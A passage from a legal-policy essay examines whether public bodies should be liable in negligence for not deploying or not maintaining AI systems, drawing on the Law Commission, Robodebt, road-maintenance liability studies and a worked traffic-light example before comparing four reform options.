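Counsel's *Hoffmann wants public body proposal dropped* (2009) reports that Lord Hoffmann called the proposal "an absolutely terrible idea" and warned of the financial burden on public bodies. APIL, an association of lawyers who represent injured people, objected that victims should not have to prove serious fault just because the defendant was a public body. It also criticised the Commission's figures on what government departments owed.

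The Commission abandoned the proposal in May 2010. It still saw good arguments for reform, but Local Government Lawyer reports that it considered further work impractical because of opposition, particularly from the government, and a lack of data on what public bodies paid in compensation. Without that data, nobody could estimate how much the reform would increase those payments.

The Law Commission recommended that the government start publishing the figures. Its report *Administrative Redress* records that, after a pilot in two departments, the government decided not to require departments to include the information in their annual reports and accounts.

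## Should the rule govern AI that is not deployed or not maintained?

The case for the rule rests on five claims: public bodies should owe no more than private persons; elected bodies should decide how to spend public money; other remedies are good enough; liability would drain budgets and make officials defensive; and judges have no stable standard to apply when the best available system changes within months. One can accept some of these claims and reject others. Each should also be tested separately against bodies that never adopted a system and bodies that adopted one and let it decay, because a claim that justifies sparing the first group from liability may not justify sparing the second.

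### No more than a private person

English judges compare a police force to a passer-by, who has no duty to help someone in danger. The barrister John-Paul Swoboda, writing about *Tindall*, objects that the law already adjusts duties to status, since it expects less of a young child than of an adult or a company. He argues that if status can reduce a duty, the status of an institution responsible for safe roads should be able to increase one.

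He also shows how arbitrary the present line can look. The officer on the A413 put out a warning sign and took it away again, so he had not made matters worse. If he had taken away someone else's identical sign, he would have made matters worse, even though drivers would have faced the same ice without warning in either case.

The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) argues that governments should meet a higher standard than others because they exercise public power. That is a good reason for a department to take care when it uses software to cut someone's benefits. The argument is weaker against a council that declines to buy flood software, since the council is not using its power over anyone. A defender of the rule can add that Parliament can create a right to damages where it wants one.

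The comparison with private persons works fairly well for non-deployment, because no company owes strangers a duty to launch a new service, however useful it would be.

A public body that fails to maintain its AI is much more like a company that sells a monitoring service than like a passer-by. If a burglar alarm company lets its software go out of date, a customer can sue it for breach of contract, because English law requires the company to provide the service with reasonable care. People who depend on a police force's software have fewer rights, because they have no contract with the force and it usually owes them no duty of care. This difference could be justified on the ground that the alarm customer paid for a specific promise, but someone who calls the police cannot switch to another force.

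### Who decides how to spend the money

Suppose a hospital trust has £1 million and can buy diagnostic software or hire nurses. If it hires nurses, a patient whose cancer the software would have found can show a court her scan. If it buys the software, the patients who suffer for lack of nurses are much harder to identify. A judge therefore sees the harm from one choice more clearly than the harm from the other, and any damages come out of the same budget. This is the best reason for leaving such choices to people who are accountable for the whole budget.

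Voters rarely learn that a government has decided not to deploy or maintain an AI system. They judge a government on many things at once, and hardly any of them could name a system that their council decided not to buy. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) treat officials as agents of the public who may pursue their own interests and hide behind secrecy. They propose using the pattern of a system's mistakes to decide when an agency must disclose more. If a benefits model often refused people who qualified but seldom paid people who did not, the agency would have to disclose more about the model or justify not doing so. That would give voters better information without asking a judge to change the budget.

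Budget choices are therefore a strong reason not to allow claims over a failure to deploy AI. Elections supervise those choices badly, but a judge who hears one claim at a time would not do better.

The argument is weaker for maintenance because often nobody made a choice. De Mot and Faure (2016), in *Discretion and the Economics of Defensive Behaviour by Public Bodies*, compared England, France and Germany and found that public bodies mainly have immunity where the right decision is very uncertain, and often lack it where the law specifies exactly what they must do. They think this pattern makes economic sense, and that English law follows it less closely than French or German law. The right decision is uncertain when a body is choosing whether to buy a new model, but not when an Act requires it to run a test every month.

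A deliberate cut to the maintenance budget falls in between. If judges ignored the lack of money, as they do in claims about English road maintenance, a council would have to protect its software budget at the expense of services that nobody can sue over.

### Whether other remedies are enough

Court orders, complaints and human rights claims seldom lead to large payments, and courts rarely order a public body to buy anything. Defenders of the rule can still argue that these remedies put pressure on public bodies at a lower cost than damages.

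Robodebt is the main evidence against them. For *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, Fraser and Stardust (2025) interviewed 20 Australian litigators, academics and campaigners about lawsuits over automated decisions. They argue that the threat of liability stopped Robodebt after tribunal rulings, news reports, and reports by an ombudsman and a Senate committee had failed to. This overstates the role of damages. The Commonwealth first conceded in a test case about whether a debt was valid, which a court can decide without deciding whether anyone was negligent. Robodebt is therefore better evidence that a court case can work when complaints fail than that the threat of damages can.

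However, Terry Carney, a former tribunal member and one of the people interviewed, pointed out that Australian courts can review only whether a government decision was lawful, not whether it was a good one. A neglected model that has become outdated may make many bad but lawful decisions, which a court order could not correct.

People must also know that a system exists before they can complain about it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which examines AI governance in North Carolina, warns that an agency can perform every internal duty without the person affected ever learning that it used AI. Someone who doesn't know this cannot sue either, so the warning supports a duty to tell people about AI as much as it supports damages.

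The claim that other remedies suffice is therefore doubtful both when a public body never adopts an AI system and when it fails to maintain one. Someone harmed because a body never adopted a system has few other remedies, but this is unjust only if the body owed her the system. When a body neglects software it already uses, a court order to test it may protect people in the future, but it does not help someone the software has already hurt.

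### Twelve deaths prevented, three caused

Another argument is that the rule encourages officials to make the wrong choice. If people can sue a public body only for what it does, the body risks claims by using a useful system but not by refusing it.

Suppose 20 people a year die at a city's road junctions. An AI system to control the traffic lights would prevent 12 of these deaths but cause three others by giving drivers confusing signals, reducing the total to 11. If the council installs the system, the families of the three people killed can argue that it made matters worse. At £400,000 for each death for which the council is liable, it would pay £1.2 million a year if they all won. If the council never installs the system, the families of the 12 people who would have been saved have no claim.

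| What the council does | Deaths a year | Deaths it might have to pay for | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old lights | 20 | 0 | £0 |
| Installs the system and maintains it | 11 | 3 | £1.2 million |
| Installs the system and neglects it, so that it prevents only 5 deaths | 18 | 3 | £1.2 million |
| Installs the system, then switches it off with proper notice | 20 | 0 | £0 |

Installing the system saves nine lives and exposes the council to claims of up to £1.2 million. Maintaining it saves seven lives a year compared with neglecting it, but does not reduce the damages. The rule would give the council a reason to repair the system if neglect made it cause more deaths, but not if the system had only become less useful.

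The table exaggerates the problem in one respect. The three families would have to prove carelessness, and a council that had tested the system thoroughly might well win. If each claim had a one in three chance of succeeding, the council would expect to pay £400,000. The gap is also smaller for hospitals, which already owe their patients a duty of care, than for road authorities.

Officials also care about more than damages. Even at the full £1.2 million, the council would pay about £133,000 for each of the nine lives saved. The Department for Transport values preventing a road death at more than £2 million when it appraises road schemes, so a council that used anything close to that figure would install the system.

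Public opinion may push the other way. According to the OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*, people tend to lose trust in an AI system after a single failure but forgive similar mistakes by humans. Three deaths caused by a computer would probably lead the news, but reporters couldn't interview the 12 people who got home safely because nobody would know who they were.

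Politicians do have reasons to launch new systems. Régis and colleagues observe that short political cycles favour visible modernisation over preparing for failures. Opening a new control centre, for example, attracts more public attention than updating its software. Elections and budgets may therefore partly correct the incentive against adopting AI, but strengthen the incentive to neglect it once it is in use.

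Inquiries are a more promising source of pressure because they can examine what officials failed to do. But they usually follow disasters, and 12 separate crashes in a year may never be seen as a disaster.

Letting people sue over non-adoption would fix the incentive only imperfectly, because the council could pay too much or too little. In theory, it should pay £4.8 million for the 12 deaths the system would have prevented, but nobody would know which 12 they were. As with the missed cancers, families with only statistical evidence would all win or all lose. Here all 20 could win, and the council would pay £8 million. If the system would have prevented only nine of the 20 deaths, the council would pay nothing.

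Fear of claims could also lead councils to buy bad systems. Régis and colleagues cite a finding that more than 80 per cent of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other projects. A judge should not hold a council liable for refusing a product that did not work, but a council that cannot tell good products from bad ones might buy something simply to have a defence in court.

### Does liability change what officials do?

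Ireland and Scotland allow an unusually direct comparison because Ireland kept the immunity for unrepaired roads, while Scotland never had it. For *The Public Management of Liability Risks*, Halliday, Ilan and Scott surveyed councils in both countries and studied seven of them closely in 2008 and 2009.

Some Irish councils withdrew road maintenance for fear of claims, as the incentive argument predicts. Most went on making repairs when people complained, and a few inspected their roads regularly though the law did not require it. Halliday and colleagues attribute this partly to engineers' professional commitment to good roads and partly to pressure from complaints. Staff also doubted that local judges would apply the immunity strictly.

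In Scotland, where councils could be liable for doing nothing, the researchers found little sign of the harm that opponents of liability fear. Councils received an average of 202 road claims each in 2006, down from between 225 and 267 a year in the early 1990s. Liability insurance made up about 8 per cent of one council's total premium and just over 20 per cent of another's. The three Scottish councils in the study did not charge road departments in proportion to the claims against them. This protected the money for repairs but gave road managers no direct financial reason to prevent accidents. A professional association of road engineers did more to get the councils to follow the law than the councils' risk managers did.

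Scottish councils also found ways to protect themselves from claims without making anyone safer. On one inspection, workmen patched a pavement they had already repaired several times, because buses kept mounting the kerb and breaking it up. They joked that the new patch would not last past lunch. The repair still protected the council from claims until the next inspection or complaint, which might be months away. A council could do the same with software by running the required accuracy test each month, filing the result and leaving the model unchanged. Halliday and colleagues could not say whether Scotland's approach produced safer roads than Ireland's.

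The evidence of defensive behaviour is stronger in medicine. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) summarises a study of the US military health system by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber. Serving soldiers treated by military doctors on a base cannot sue for malpractice, but their relatives can, and so can soldiers treated at civilian hospitals. The study compared these groups and also used the closure of base hospitals, which moved many soldiers to places where they could sue. Patients who could not sue received about 5 per cent less inpatient care by cost and 22 per cent less diagnostic testing. The researchers found no evidence that these patients' health suffered, but did not regard this as conclusive.

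Doctors who can be sued therefore seem to order some tests that do patients little good. A hospital that could be sued for lacking AI might buy diagnostic software for the same reason. The effect could be larger or smaller outside the military, because military doctors are more likely to be salaried and serving soldiers are healthier than most patients.

De Mot and Faure (2014), in *Public Authority Liability and the Chilling Effect*, report that some studies of public bodies in general find defensive behaviour and others do not. They attribute the confusion to the lack of a theory of what causes such behaviour. Norton (2018), in *Is “Defensive Practice” Defensible?*, reports that lawyers in New Zealand are also divided, with some expecting liability to make officials timid and others expecting it to make them careful.

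Both can be right, depending on the easiest way to avoid a claim. A council that can avoid claims only by testing its model will probably test it, but if it can also avoid them by having no model, it may do without one, as the Irish councils did with repairs. Liability for non-deployment would therefore encourage defensive buying, and the number of possible claims would grow with every new product on the market. Liability for non-maintenance would apply only to systems a body already had, so it should cost less. Its main danger is that it would discourage bodies from adopting AI at all.

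Officials also fear being blamed personally. The OECD notes that a civil servant who rejects an AI system's advice and turns out to be wrong will seem doubly responsible, which gives her a reason to follow the advice even when she doubts it. South Korea has tried to address officials' fear of buying AI. Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared* describes provisions, due to take effect in July 2026, under which state institutions must give AI products priority consideration when purchasing. Officials are not liable for resulting losses unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Digital Today explains that this protects them from having to compensate their own institutions. The exemption therefore makes adoption safer for officials without limiting claims by members of the public whom the system harms, but it does not encourage officials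 to maintain the systems they buy.

### A standard that changes within months

Suppose a council takes 18 months to choose and install a system, and three better ones come out in the meantime. If someone sued the council for not having the best system, a judge would have to pick a date for the comparison and then assess products that nobody had tried on the council's own data and that might all be obsolete by the trial.

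In negligence cases, though, courts judge a council only against what a reasonable council would have had at the time, and a profession can help to establish what that was. British road engineers wrote a code that recommended inspecting main roads every month, link roads every three months and local roads once a year. Halliday and colleagues found that the courts had largely accepted these intervals as the standard of care.

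Such a code would be harder to write for choosing AI, because roads change slowly and engineers had decades of experience to draw on. A profession that writes its own standard may also set it too low. The lack of a stable standard is at present a serious objection to liability for not deploying AI, except where a tool has become so common and well tested that any competent body would have it.

This objection is much weaker against liability for poor maintenance, because a judge can compare the system with its own earlier results rather than with other companies' latest releases. A code could require a council to measure accuracy every month. If accuracy fell by more than a set amount, the council would have to repair the system, warn people or withdraw it by a deadline. However, a supplier may stop supporting an old version. The council can then maintain the service only by buying a replacement,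 so a question about maintenance becomes one about adoption.

### A right to the use of algorithms

Coglianese and Hefter (2022), in *From Negative to Positive Algorithm Rights*, think that people may eventually be entitled to have the government use AI. They compare AI with DNA analysis, breathalysers and radar speed detectors, which people first resisted, then accepted and eventually demanded. They expect the present calls for a right to be free from government algorithms to fade too, partly because people will notice how many errors human officials make and how biased they can be. In their view, if AI tools become more standardised, with qualified staff, thorough audits and real oversight, they may perform so much better than the present system that a right to their use would be justified.

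In *The Law of AI for Good*, Lobel similarly complains that lawyers concentrate on preventing AI from doing harm and neglect how the law should direct its use for good. The OECD also lists "risks of inaction" among the dangers of AI in government.

The historical comparison supports a narrower right than it first seems to. Police use DNA analysis, breathalysers and radar mainly to establish whether someone broke the law. Someone the state wants to punish already has a right to a fair decision, and better technology changes what fairness requires. The comparison therefore helps a person accused of benefit fraud, who could reasonably demand that the department use an accurate tool instead of a crude one. It is less help to someone whose house floods, because she first has to show that the council owed her protection.

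A right to the use of AI could be enforced without damages. A court could order a department to reconsider a decision with a better tool. This would avoid most of the difficulty of proving what an unused system would have done. Coglianese and Hefter also make the right depend on mature tools with proper oversight. A government that took this condition seriously would have to maintain its systems before anyone could have a right to them.

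### Four options

Lawmakers could leave the rule alone or replace it in one of three ways. The table compares the options.

| Option | Who would receive money | What officials would have to do | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule | People whom the body made worse off or already owed a duty of care | Avoid making matters worse and keep any responsibility they assume | The UK Supreme Court, as a statement of the present law |
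| Keep it for non-deployment, but add a duty to maintain | The same people, plus those harmed by careless neglect of a system in use | Monitor each system, then repair it, warn people or withdraw it, and keep records | Parliament, for roads; Qian's proposed duty of care for welfare algorithms overlaps with it |
| Liability for serious fault | People harmed by seriously bad conduct, whether action or inaction | Avoid serious failures and record the reasons for important decisions | The Law Commission in 2008, before it dropped the idea |
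| No-fault fund | Everyone harmed in a way the fund covers | Report harm and perhaps pay a levy | New Zealand has one for accidents in general |

Keeping the rule is the cheapest option and the easiest to predict. In the traffic light example, there would still be no damages for the seven deaths a year that maintenance would have prevented. Swoboda would prefer either a duty that matches a body's responsibilities or an openly stated immunity that covers both actions and omissions. The immunity would at least make the aim of protecting public money explicit. But it would take away claims like Mrs Robinson's, and he warns that it might breach the right to a fair hearing under the European Convention on Human Rights.

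A maintenance duty would follow the law on roads, including the defence of reasonable care. Causation would need special attention, because maintenance would have prevented only seven of the 15 deaths that the neglected traffic lights failed to prevent. Since that is less than half, families with only statistical evidence would all lose. Lawmakers could require councils to keep the data needed to replay a crash through a properly maintained version of the system, and could presume causation if a council had not kept it.

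They would also have to decide whether a tight budget is a defence. Refusing the defence might deter a small council from installing the lights, but a council that could rely on it could underfund its software and then blame its budget. A possible compromise is to let the council choose its budget when it adopts a system, then hold it to its published maintenance plan until it gives notice of a change.

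A regulator, rather than victims, could enforce such a duty. *Between Niti and Nyaya* contrasts Colorado's replacement AI law, which only the state's attorney general can enforce, with a North Carolina bill that would let people sue. Leaving enforcement to a regulator would make costs more predictable and could catch neglect before anyone was hurt, but it would not pay for a victim's care.

Public bodies could be made liable for serious fault both when they fail to deploy AI and when they fail to maintain it. A council might have to pay damages if it rejected a free and well-proven system without reading the evidence, or if it ignored repeated warnings about a failing model. Officials could protect themselves by recording sensible reasons for their decisions, and those records would be useful in themselves. But the families of the three people killed by the traffic lights might lose if the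 council had been only ordinarily careless, just as Mrs Robinson might have lost under the Law Commission's proposal.

A no-fault fund would compensate people without requiring proof of carelessness. If central government paid for it, the council would no longer lose money by installing the lights, which would remove the incentive to refuse a useful system. But the council would also lose no money if it neglected the lights, unless the fund charged more to bodies with poor records.

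The fund would still have to decide which deaths to cover. It could identify the three that the system caused, at least in principle. To cover non-deployment, it would have to pay for the 12 deaths that a system would have prevented, but nobody could tell which 12 those were, so it would probably pay all 20 families at every set of old lights. It would then be general accident insurance, which New Zealand already has. The accident insurer there pays for injuries whether or not anyone was at fault, and in return people generally cannot sue for compensation.
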